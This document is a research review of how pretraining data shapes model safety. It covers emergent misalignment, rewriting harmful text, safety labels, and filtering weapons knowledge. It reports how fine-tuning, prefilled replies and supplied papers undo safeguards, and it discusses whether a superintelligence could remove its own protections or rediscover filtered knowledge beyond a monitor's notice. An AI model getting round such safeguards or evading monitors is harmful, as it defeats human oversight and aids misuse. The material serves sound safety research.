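The scenarios are also a fairly easy test, because another AI wrote them and the model only has to choose between two options, as in the dilemmas that Minder and colleagues used. General good role models seem to help less, since the benefit was much smaller when the researchers instead added stories such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a kind AI companion.

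Neither removing the discussion of AI nor adding good examples protected the models from emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned the first four models in the table on bad medical, financial and sports advice. All four became misaligned, and none was consistently better than the rest. After this fine-tuning, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. By contrast, harmless fine-tuning on programming and multiple-choice questions left the differences between the models largely intact.

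### Explaining harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep what harmful web pages can teach while changing how they present it. They used classifiers to score each page for harm from 0 to 5, and had a language model rewrite the mildly harmful ones with explanations. For example, a page about a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was and why it was wrong. They turned the worst pages into conversations where someone refuses a harmful request, and then into short moral lessons.

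Their models had 1.7 billion weights. After ordinary safety training, all of them refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths, which contains nothing harmful but tends to wear away safety training:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths training |
|---|---|
| All pages, unmarked | 38.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 for harm | 43.8% |
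| Harmless pages plus rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

In the first three rows, explaining bad material worked better than hiding it or showing it unmarked. Compared with showing it unmarked, explaining it lowered the figure by about five points and hiding it raised the figure by five. Both differences are small, and hiding it meant keeping only pages with a score of zero, which also removed a lot of mild and useful text. Adding refusals and moral lessons together lowered the figure by almost 14 points more, but they include instruction in good conduct as well as showing what is bad.

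Another method reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to about 8%. The researchers scattered a marker through harmful passages in the pretraining text, so the model learned to predict the marker near harmful content. As the model wrote an answer, a program called SafeBeam compared several possible continuations at each step and discarded the half most likely to lead to the marker. When the researchers added the markers only in fine-tuning, about 30% of harmful requests succeeded.

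These figures measure whether a model helps people who ask for something harmful, so they are mainly evidence about misuse, not about the model's own aims.

Another experiment found that explaining harmful text worked worse than deleting it. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on sentences about an invented world of drugs and their effects. A model was allowed to list heart failure as a drug's side effect, because patients need to know about side effects, but it was not supposed to name a drug for someone who wanted to cause heart failure.

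The researchers deleted every sentence that answered the second kind of question, but the model could still work out the answer by reasoning backwards from the side effects. When an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, the model gave a harmful answer 30.6% of the time. After harmless fine-tuning, it did so 43.2% of the time. When the researchers instead rewrote the sentences to call the outcome dangerous, the figures were higher, at 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from about 73% to 54%.

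The two results may differ because the rewritten sentences in the drug world called heart failure dangerous but still revealed which drug causes it. The lynching postcard contains no instructions for causing harm, and a developer wants to change the attitude a model might learn from it. This suggests deleting text that is harmful because of its instructions, which is the reasoning behind removing weapons knowledge, and explaining text that is harmful because of the attitudes or conduct it displays. This is an inference from two small studies that used different methods, and neither tested the distinction directly.

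A model that has seen less about a subject is sometimes better at refusing questions about it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words or pieces of words from the pretraining text instead of whole documents, then taught the models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The filtered models refused health questions substantially more often than an unfiltered model. Perhaps the subject stood out more because it was unfamiliar.

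### Where the warning goes

Putting a warning in front of bad text can teach a model to produce that kind of text. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) gives the example of a comment that tells programmers not to use the insecure code below it. A model trained to predict the next word learns that insecure code follows such comments, so it writes insecure code when it sees one. The paper concludes that, as far as learning is concerned, developers should treat these examples as if they were recommendations.

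*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a way to use the same habit. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on about 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from Reddit. During training, they instructed the model to write that kind of reply, and it was less toxic afterwards when the instruction was absent. The wording of the instruction mattered, since asking for something that would set off a moderation system did not work, although it described the same replies.

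In both cases the model seems to learn that bad text follows a certain label. That is useful if the label never appears again, but harmful if the label is a warning people use every day. Learning this may also leave the model with a trigger, like the mentions of fishing trips that brought out misalignment in experiments by Dubiński and colleagues.

Li, Tang and colleagues put the label after the text instead. They split the pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier add the label "safe" or "unsafe" after each one. After each "unsafe" label, they also inserted the marker that normally ends a document. A model trained this way learns to check what it has just written and stop if it is harmful. In the invented drug world, it gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time when an attacker wrote the start of its reply and 2.2% after harmless fine-tuning, with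 no loss of accuracy on harmless questions. The model was also trained on the filtered text, so the result reflects both hiding the worst sentences and labelling the rest.

The researchers then used the method on ordinary web text, with models of 1.7 billion weights. After fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, the model with safety verdicts complied with 7% of harmful requests, while an ordinary model and the one from Maini and colleagues both complied with more than 75%. The low figure depends on two measures that require the developer to control the fine-tuning and the prompt. The researchers mixed a few of the model's original training examples into the harmful fine-tuning, and afterwards they prompted it to begin each answer with a safety check. Without these measures, it complied with 79.5%.

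So a developer who sells fine-tuning as a service could use the method, but it gives little protection once anyone can download the model and retrain it. A superintelligence that could alter its own training might likewise be able to undo the protection, though none of these experiments involves a model that tries to remove its own safeguards.

### When to introduce the material

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether language models benefit from reading harmless text before they are taught about harm. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and markers from *Safety Pretraining* at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model read only harmless text.

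When text was generated in the usual way, the safest models were generally those trained on the safety material from 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% worked best. SafeBeam worked best when the markers were present from the start of pretraining, presumably because it relies on a strong association between the marker and harmful content. Starting later also means less safety material, but the amount alone can't explain the results, since models trained on more of it were not consistently safer.

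Straight after pretraining, the model that had read only harmless text was the least safe. This agrees with the earlier finding from Maini and colleagues but does not independently confirm it, because all five researchers also worked on that study and reused its data.

Models can apparently learn good conduct late in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) added safety text to the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. On one standard set of harmful requests, a measure of how much subsequent training eroded the model's safety fell from 11.8 to 7.2. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about well-behaved AIs worked about as well when added only in the last 1% of training as when included throughout, at least when the prompt asked the model to be harmless.

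Hiding material has to start early, because removing text later doesn't undo what the model has already learned from it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering only towards the end of training is exponentially worse than filtering throughout. A developer who is unsure which text to remove therefore has to decide before pretraining, whereas one who plans to add good examples can try several versions on the same partly trained model.

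### Errors marked as errors

Toxic posts and scheming robots differ in kind from the honest mistakes in the prescribing records. The best evidence on marked mistakes comes from mathematics. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a program to generate school-style problems and trained models from scratch on the worked solutions. In some versions they inserted wrong steps, each followed by a "go back" marker and then the right step. The wrong steps imitated the common mistake of starting to calculate a quantity before knowing the numbers it depends on.

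On the hardest problems in one set, models trained on flawless solutions got 78% right. Models trained on solutions with a 50% chance of a corrected error before each step got 94% right, even though they saw fewer problems because the total amount of training text was the same. The models did not learn to make mistakes often. Those trained with a 20% chance of an error went back to correct an error fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

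The models detected errors much more easily than they corrected them. Even models trained only on flawless solutions often showed internal signs that they had made a mistake, but using those signs to make a model retry a step raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on corrected errors did not teach models to correct their own. Retraining the whole model did, but it took about as much computing as pretraining, which is a reason to include marked errors from the start.

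Studies of fine-tuning also suggest that showing a model labelled mistakes can help it. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023), researchers collected wrong solutions from several language models, had GPT-4 correct them, and added the corrections to a set of sound solutions. The benefit was sometimes small, as when a 70-billion-parameter model improved from 84.2% to 85.3% on a test of common sense. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that answers labelled as wrong improved a model's accuracy more than correct answers did, and that plausible wrong answers helped most. Human mistakes are usually plausible, so records of them might be especially useful.

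These experiments give fairly good evidence that models can learn more about solving problems from errors marked as errors than from text without errors. None of them included a model trained on the same errors without the marks. Krestnikov did train very small models on unmarked errors alongside correct solutions to the same problems, and at best they only mildly preferred the correct ones. But his task and models were different, so we can only infer that marking the errors is what helps.

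The mathematics experiments don't show whether marked errors would help a model understand people. The errors came from programs or other models, and the researchers tested whether the trained models got the right answer, not whether they could predict where a person would go wrong. A model might become very good at avoiding a mistake without learning who makes it or why.

The prescribing records could test both inferences. Researchers could train one model on the prescriptions with the errors removed, another with the errors left unmarked, and a third with a correction and the doctor's explanation after each error. They could test each model on choosing a safe dose and on predicting which dose a tired junior doctor would write. The correction should probably come after the wrong dose, because a model trained repeatedly on "a common mistake is" followed by a dangerous dose may learn to produce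 the dangerous dose.

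## Can dangerous knowledge be left out of training, and what does that cost?

A nerve gas recipe still works with a warning attached, so the obvious precaution is to leave such recipes out of the pretraining data. In experiments on fairly small models, this kind of filtering has greatly reduced what a model knows about a dangerous subject, with little effect on its knowledge of most other subjects. It can, however, weaken the model's knowledge of closely related harmless subjects, and anyone with the right documents can give the model the missing information later.

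All of these experiments are about misuse, measuring how much a model knows that could help someone make a weapon. None of them tests whether leaving that knowledge out gives the model better goals.

### Building a filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data and published most of the details of each step.

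The developers must first decide what the model should not know. A test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous to publish, so the team used a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless but related topics, such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. Someone planning an attack would need much of this knowledge, and so would many medical researchers.

Next, the developers need labelled examples. The team collected about 198,000 documents. Experts had labelled some as hazardous and others as ordinary biology, and a language model labelled the general text.

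They used these examples to train a small classifier that estimates how likely a document is to be hazardous. Running even a small classifier on hundreds of millions of documents is slow, so the team screened them first with a faster check. A language model compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 hazardous papers, and any document with fewer than two of these terms passed immediately. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way, and the classifier ran only on the rest. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

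The developers then choose a threshold and delete every document that scores above it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 documents in a million are dangerous. A low threshold might catch 950 of them but also delete 2% of the harmless documents, which is about 20,000, or 21 for every dangerous document caught. A higher threshold might delete only 0.1% of the harmless documents but miss 300 of the dangerous ones.

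O'Brien and colleagues preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their weak filter did the same for most of the training, but used the classifier in the last stage, which trained the models on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality and more specialised text. In that stage the weak filter removed about 5% of the documents, compared with 9% for the strong filter.

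Deleting so much science also leaves a model with less knowledge of ordinary biology, so developers may need to replace what they remove. In the last stage of the weak version, the team compensated with documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved. O'Brien has since said that this step matters more than it seems to, and that adding general biology prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge.

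Finally, the developers train one model on the filtered text and another on the original text, and compare them. The team's models had 6.9 billion weights and were each trained on 550 billion tokens. The tests have to cover the filtered subject, related harmless subjects (here, school and college biology) and everything else, and they have to measure knowledge rather than skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on the original questions, so the team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version of the test, in which the model judged each answer separately, without comparing it with the others.

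### Putting the knowledge back

On the harder version, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. The team found no drop in scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense.

Because these models were meant to be safe to publish, the team also tested whether someone who downloaded one could restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous topics improved but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Circuit breaking, one of the best of these, trains a finished model to scramble its own internal activity when it processes dangerous material. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia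 text with no hazardous content undid it, but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous topics.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They think getting good data would be harder, since the hazardous papers and test questions they used had cost their creators over $200,000.

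Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn to fill in missing parts of proteins, much as a language model learns to predict words. Biologists use such models to predict what a mutation will do, but someone could misuse them to make a virus more dangerous. The filter had a bigger effect on larger models. In the largest, with 3 billion weights, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations fell by 0.124 on average for viral proteins and barely changed for other proteins. But the missing data were easy to get, and fine-tuning on them restored the lost abilities almost completely, for at most about $80.

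The filter's effect was also uneven. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the correlation for the influenza family fell by only 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the filter barely affected influenza.

The $80 is closer to a minimum than a typical cost, because databases of viral proteins are public and already in the form the model needs. Someone who wanted to teach a language model about weapons would have to find or write good instructions. Even so, filtering seems to protect a downloadable model mainly when the missing information is hard to find.

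Someone who has the dangerous information may be able to put it in the prompt instead of training the model on it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous papers and gave the models the abstract that contained each answer, and the filtered models answered them well. Circuit breaking was a better defence here because it made models worse at using the abstracts, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking were generally the most robust. But none of the models withstood an attacker who fine-tuned them first and then supplied the abstracts.

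In 2025 the team thought this gap might not matter much, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. In the autumn of 2026, one of them wrote that the team's paper had been too optimistic. By then this researcher was using AI agents to run experiments around the clock and found them extremely helpful, despite already knowing how to code. A capable assistant can likewise be very useful to an attacker who has all the relevant papers but lacks the skill to use them.

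The team also tested whether teaching models falsehoods would work better than filtering alone. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, making subtle changes in one version and adding constant, irrelevant references to school biology in another. They mixed these papers into the last stage of training. The false papers gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well, and that errors made one document at a time did not produce a coherent false belief. The second explanation agrees with the earlier evidence that a falsehood needs a whole story around it to be convincing.

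They argue that filtering works on biology but not on abuse because facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be rude or obliging without any special knowledge. They also checked some of the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on pages free of harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

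### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main result is that filtering reduced a model's score on questions about such weapons by 33%. The score itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The questions had four options, so a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, and the researchers counted only the margin above that:

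reduction = (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

This is a reasonable way to measure the change, but the scores include correct guesses. If each model knows some of the answers and guesses the rest, the unfiltered model's score of 33.7% means it knows about 12% of them, and the filtered model's 30.8% means it knows about 8%. The drop in score is well outside the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, so the filter had an effect. But the unfiltered model knew little about weapons, and the filtered one kept about two-thirds of that knowledge.

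O'Brien and colleagues found scores close to chance, at least on their harder test. The two teams used different models, filters and questions, so it's hard to tell why their results differ so much.

Chen and colleagues compared six ways of finding dangerous documents. They had no labelled examples, so they had language models write some. The most accurate method was to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's stronger models at the time, a description of what to look for. It scored 0.96, where 1 means no missed documents and no false alarms. A much smaller model they fine-tuned for the job scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used the small model, and in one version added Sonnet as a second step.

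The second step backfired, and the model trained on text that passed both steps did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the invented documents Sonnet had done so well on, and that a written description may not capture what makes a document dangerous. A classifier's accuracy on labelled examples is therefore a poor guide to how the filter will affect a model. The reliable way to find out is to train a model on the filtered text, which is expensive for a large model.

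Setting the threshold too low mainly hurt the model's performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, the researchers found no significant loss in those subjects or in general knowledge, mathematics, code or prose. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge.

### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents discards a lot of harmless text. For example, an article about growing vegetables in water may mention *E. coli* and salmonella in one sentence. A developer who wants to remove medical knowledge must either delete the whole article or keep the sentence about bacteria. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, tests removing only the unwanted words. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were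 too small to do anything truly dangerous. They wanted the models to lose medical knowledge but keep biology, which is about as close to medicine as a harmless subject could be to a harmful one.

The experiments tested two methods. With masking, the model still reads the medical words, but training doesn't reward it for predicting them. With removal, a blank marker replaces each medical word, so the model never sees the word.

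Researchers trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, some on data with medical words removed and others on data with whole medical documents removed. They measured how well each model predicted medical text, then worked out how much less computing an ordinary model would need to do equally well. At the largest size, an ordinary model needed less than one seven-thousandth of the computing to match a model trained with words removed, and about one-thirtieth to match one trained with documents removed.

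The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When removing words and removing documents reduced performance in medicine equally, removing words reduced performance in biology less. Performance still fell slightly in biology, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

The filter became more effective as the models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights, but the trend is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The absolute level matters more to a developer concerned about whether a model can help with a weapon.

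The filter also depends on an accurate classifier. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some words, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removes more, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

The filtered models produced false statements about medicine instead of simply disclaiming any knowledge of it. One model's output described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, and another's listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer. Leaving knowledge out of training can therefore produce the same kind of fluent error as training on falsehoods, which would be a problem for a hospital whose assistant was trained without any material on poisons. Such a model needs further training to refuse questions about the omitted subject.

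How well that training works depends on the type of filter. Only the model with medical words removed learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered one without also refusing ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford also compared the filters with a leading method of unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge:

| Type of filter | Fine-tuning text needed to restore medicine, compared with unlearning | Behaviour after training to refuse health questions |
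|---|---|---|
| Whole documents deleted | 1.5 times as much | Refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions |
| Medical words masked | 3 times as much | Refused health questions slightly less often than an unfiltered model |
| Medical words removed | 13 times as much | Refused health questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, and answered ordinary ones normally |

Rathi and Radford point out that refusing an unfamiliar subject is easier than recognising abuse, since abusive posts mostly use words the model has seen elsewhere. But the filtered models were bad at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer relying on unfamiliarity would probably struggle to make them refuse questions about infectious disease while still discussing neurology.

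The middle column's results are less encouraging for deleting whole documents than those of O'Brien and colleagues, who found this method more than ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as safeguards added after training. The studies used different subjects, models and safeguards, but the size of filtering's advantage over unlearning clearly varies. That filtering does better is a more consistent finding. Roland and colleagues also found that fine-tuning almost restored a model's performance after unlearning, but not after filtering. Unlearning seems mostly to hide knowledge that is still in the weights, much as imitating beginners hid Maia-2's chess ability.

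### Is filtering worth it?

In 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering wasn't the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. He began with filtering's main attraction, which is that if a model doesn't know how to make a weapon, it matters much less whether someone jailbreaks it or steals its weights.

But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on what its models could do. Removing more had mixed results. Wei thought an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to become less reliable as AIs used tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they had learned. Anthropic preferred classifiers that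 screen users' requests and the model's answers, because it can update them quickly when someone finds a new jailbreak.

O'Brien welcomed the account but wanted more evidence. Wei had not said how large the effects were, how thorough the filter was, or whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless biology. He also had not said whether the tests resembled textbook questions or real research, or whether the company had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien pointed out his team's models had scored close to chance on the hazardous questions without a notable loss on ordinary biology.

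Wei's conclusion comes from a company with much more capable models, so it is probably a better guide to how filtering would affect such models. O'Brien tested small models with multiple-choice questions, but he published the models, so other researchers can check his results. Answering a question about a virus is also much easier than helping someone grow one, and a filter could remove the facts covered by the questions while leaving most of the skills needed to grow a virus.

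They also have different situations in mind. Anthropic runs its models on its own computers, where it can screen every request. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without screening and remove its training to refuse, so its developer has few defences other than filtering the training data. Wei's argument against filtering is therefore much weaker for downloadable models, even if he is right about Anthropic's.

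Another objection is that a developer who could make filtering work wouldn't need it. A model trained without dangerous knowledge could still look it up, so the developer would need a reliable way to prevent that, and could presumably use the same controls to stop a model from repeating what it had learned in training. This would be convincing if monitoring were reliable, but a filter can still help when monitoring is imperfect. Rathi and Radford argue that an AI without the knowledge would have to search for it and reason about it at length, which would give a monitor much more to notice. Their argument applies only where someone is monitoring the AI, and it leaves open whether a much more capable system could work out the missing knowledge without searching.

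Wei thought the balance might differ for misalignment, and Chen and colleagues suggest also filtering out text that describes or encourages AI misbehaviour.

### One model for the public and another for experts

Many of the people who lose from filtering are easy to identify. Most users never ask about viral genetics, but a few thousand virologists need to. O'Brien suggested training one model on filtered text and giving that general version to 99% or more of users. A second version, pretrained further on the removed documents, would go only to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists. Rathi and Radford suggest something similar and expect that a developer could restore the knowledge fairly efficiently. In the hospital example, the toxicology department would get the fuller version and everyone else the general one.

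O'Brien and colleagues mention another way to do this, which is to leave the dangerous knowledge out of training and give vetted users a database of sensitive papers that the model can draw on. The model's ability to use information it hasn't learned would then be an advantage.

Either arrangement reduces the drawbacks of filtering without removing the danger. The fuller model could still help a dishonest biologist, and anyone who stole its weights would get everything the filter kept out of the general version. But far fewer people have access to the fuller model, so the developer can check them more carefully.

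Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering a blunt instrument because it produces a model with one fixed set of abilities, and a developer who wants a different set has to train another model. Roland and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tried to get several versions from a single training run. They added four small groups of units to each layer of a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of code. When the model was trained on virology text, it could use all its general knowledge to predict the text, but training mostly adjusted the virology units. Knowledge of virology therefore collected in those units, and the researchers could remove it by deleting them.

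Because each of four subjects can be kept or removed, one training run gives 16 versions of the model. In models with 800 million weights, deleting a subject's group of units worked nearly as well as never training on that subject, and the result was about as hard to reverse by fine-tuning. The method may also work better than ordinary filtering when labels are missing. When the researchers removed the labels from half the data, an ordinary filter let the unlabelled virology through and the model learned it. With the new method, much of what the model learned from the unlabelled virology was still stored in the virology units.

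Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and have not yet worked out how to turn one into an assistant that follows instructions. As of July 2026, Anthropic had not used the method in any of its products and wasn't sure it ever would. The company warns that some dangerous abilities may be too mixed up with general knowledge for this method or filtering to separate.

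### What developers have disclosed

Several large developers said in 2025 that they filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Stella Biderman, who also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly for competitive reasons and partly because of copyright. OpenAI disclosed that it filtered the data for its open model gpt-oss, especially for hazardous biological knowledge. This may have achieved little, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss.

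Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as the usual safeguard for specialised biology models. Evo 2's developers trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. ESM3-open's developers trained it on proteins but left out a large set of viral ones.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model with about 3 trillion weights. Moonshot had removed material related to hacking from the model's training data but kept general programming. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. The precautions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still did better than its predecessor.

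The filter may have had only a modest effect because it came late. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed the material from mid-training, which follows the main part of pretraining, and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning. Rathi and Radford found late filtering far less effective than filtering throughout. Hacking knowledge may also be hard to separate from defensive knowledge, since a programmer who can find and fix a security flaw already knows most of what is needed to exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this separation as an unsolved problem, along with whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

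The American company Reflection trained its open model, Beam, without filters for specific harms, which it left for future models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists Beam's score on a test of practical molecular biology as 48.5%, compared with less than 33% for the median expert. The company still rated the added risk of biological weapons as limited, because comparable open models already exist and several of them score higher. That is a fair assessment of what one more model adds, but every developer can say the same as long as the others don't filter, and a person looking for help with a weapon needs only one unfiltered model.

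The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering training data as one of the most durable defences for downloadable models. It also warns developers not to rely on filtering alone, because users can supply the missing information and nobody yet knows exactly which text gives a model which abilities.

Keeping filters secret has another drawback, because the same methods can remove much more than information about weapons. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments and companies could use alignment methods for censorship, points out that a simple word list can remove a particular historical event and a classifier can remove a whole viewpoint. Someone who filtered a public dataset could also affect models made by other developers who didn't know anything was missing.

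## Would a superintelligent system stay ignorant or deceived?

Withholding knowledge from a superintelligence or teaching it falsehoods can restrain it only if the ignorance or false belief lasts. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained needed someone to give them the missing papers. A much more capable AI could find or deduce the missing information itself, or notice that what it learned in training doesn't match the world.

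### Three ways to recover missing knowledge

An AI can look up a fact it lacks, deduce it from what it already knows, or find it by experiment. Which method works depends on the fact.

A theorem follows from definitions and axioms, so an AI that knows those could in principle prove it even if developers had deleted every published proof. Someone has to measure the mass of the electron, because no theory predicts it. To learn who won a village election in 1974, the AI would need a record or a witness, because nobody can deduce the result or find it by experiment.

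| Missing fact | Looking it up | Deducing it | Experimenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem | If someone has published it | Yes, from the axioms | Can suggest that it is true but can't prove it |
| The mass of the electron | Yes | Only from other measurements | Yes, with the right equipment |
| The winner of an old election | If a record survives | At best a guess from later events | No |
| How to make a known poison | If someone has published it | Partly, from general chemistry | Yes, with a laboratory |

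Combining these methods can reveal a lot from very little data. More than 2,000 years ago, Eratosthenes knew that the midsummer sun was directly overhead in a town in southern Egypt. In Alexandria, roughly 800 km to the north, shadows showed that the sun was about 7.2 degrees from overhead. That is a fiftieth of a circle, so he could work out that the distance around the Earth was about 50 × 800 km, or 40,000 km, which is very nearly right.

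The poison is the most important case for filtering. The first chemists to make it had no recipe, so a superintelligence that knew general chemistry could presumably work out much of the method. Removing general chemistry as well would make this harder but would also make the AI useless to chemists. Experiments are probably the easiest of the three to control, because the AI needs a laboratory or a person willing to work in one. They also take time, since even an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

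### Working out what no text contains

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence that an AI can deduce things its training text didn't contain. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how strongly waves can focus. Three mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports in *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* that the models produced the proof on 18 October and translated it the next day into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

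The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space it takes to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had previously proved it only in three dimensions or fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The models can't have read the proof, because nobody had found one. But they had presumably read the earlier partial results and decades of work on related problems, and extending published mathematics is easier than rebuilding a whole field that was removed from their training data. A proof also needs no measurements, unlike a method for growing a virus.

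The same result suggests that it could be hard to catch an AI rediscovering something dangerous. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians who met in London that month complained that AI companies were publishing papers almost no human could follow. If an AI worked out weapons science in that style, the people reading its reasoning might not recognise it.

There is some evidence for the natural sciences too. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) tested whether models could state exact results in materials science and gene regulation from after their training data ended. Models made more correct discoveries when the researchers trained them on a higher share of "monofacts", facts that appear only once in the training data. Earlier work had used this share to explain why models make things up, so the conditions that lead a model to invent facts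 may also help it guess true ones.

A filter that misses a few documents could leave facts appearing once instead of many times. The researchers did not study filtering, but their result gives some reason to doubt that such a filter would stop a model from guessing the rest.

### Models that stop in 1930

A more direct test is to train a model only on text from before a certain year and see whether it can discover what people found out later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They suggest testing whether such models could come up with the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935, or the ideas in Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They also cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover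 general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

They report no results on any of these discoveries, but they tested whether models of this kind could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The models saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. These models did far worse than models trained on the web, and every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, talkie saw a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Larger models did better, though progress was slow.

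This is far short of general relativity, but talkie is small by current standards, and much of its training text is full of scanning errors. In the team's experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw machine-scanned text as from the same text typed out by people. Talkie's failures are therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do.

The difficulty of keeping later knowledge out of talkie may be more relevant. The team filtered its training text for anachronisms, but some documents had the wrong date, and some old books had introductions or footnotes by later editors. An earlier, smaller version, with 7 billion weights, picked up knowledge of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The current one has picked up knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Modern scanning software was more accurate than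 older software but sometimes inserted modern facts into the old pages. Post-training caused further leaks, because a modern language model judged talkie's answers. After that stage, the smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists.

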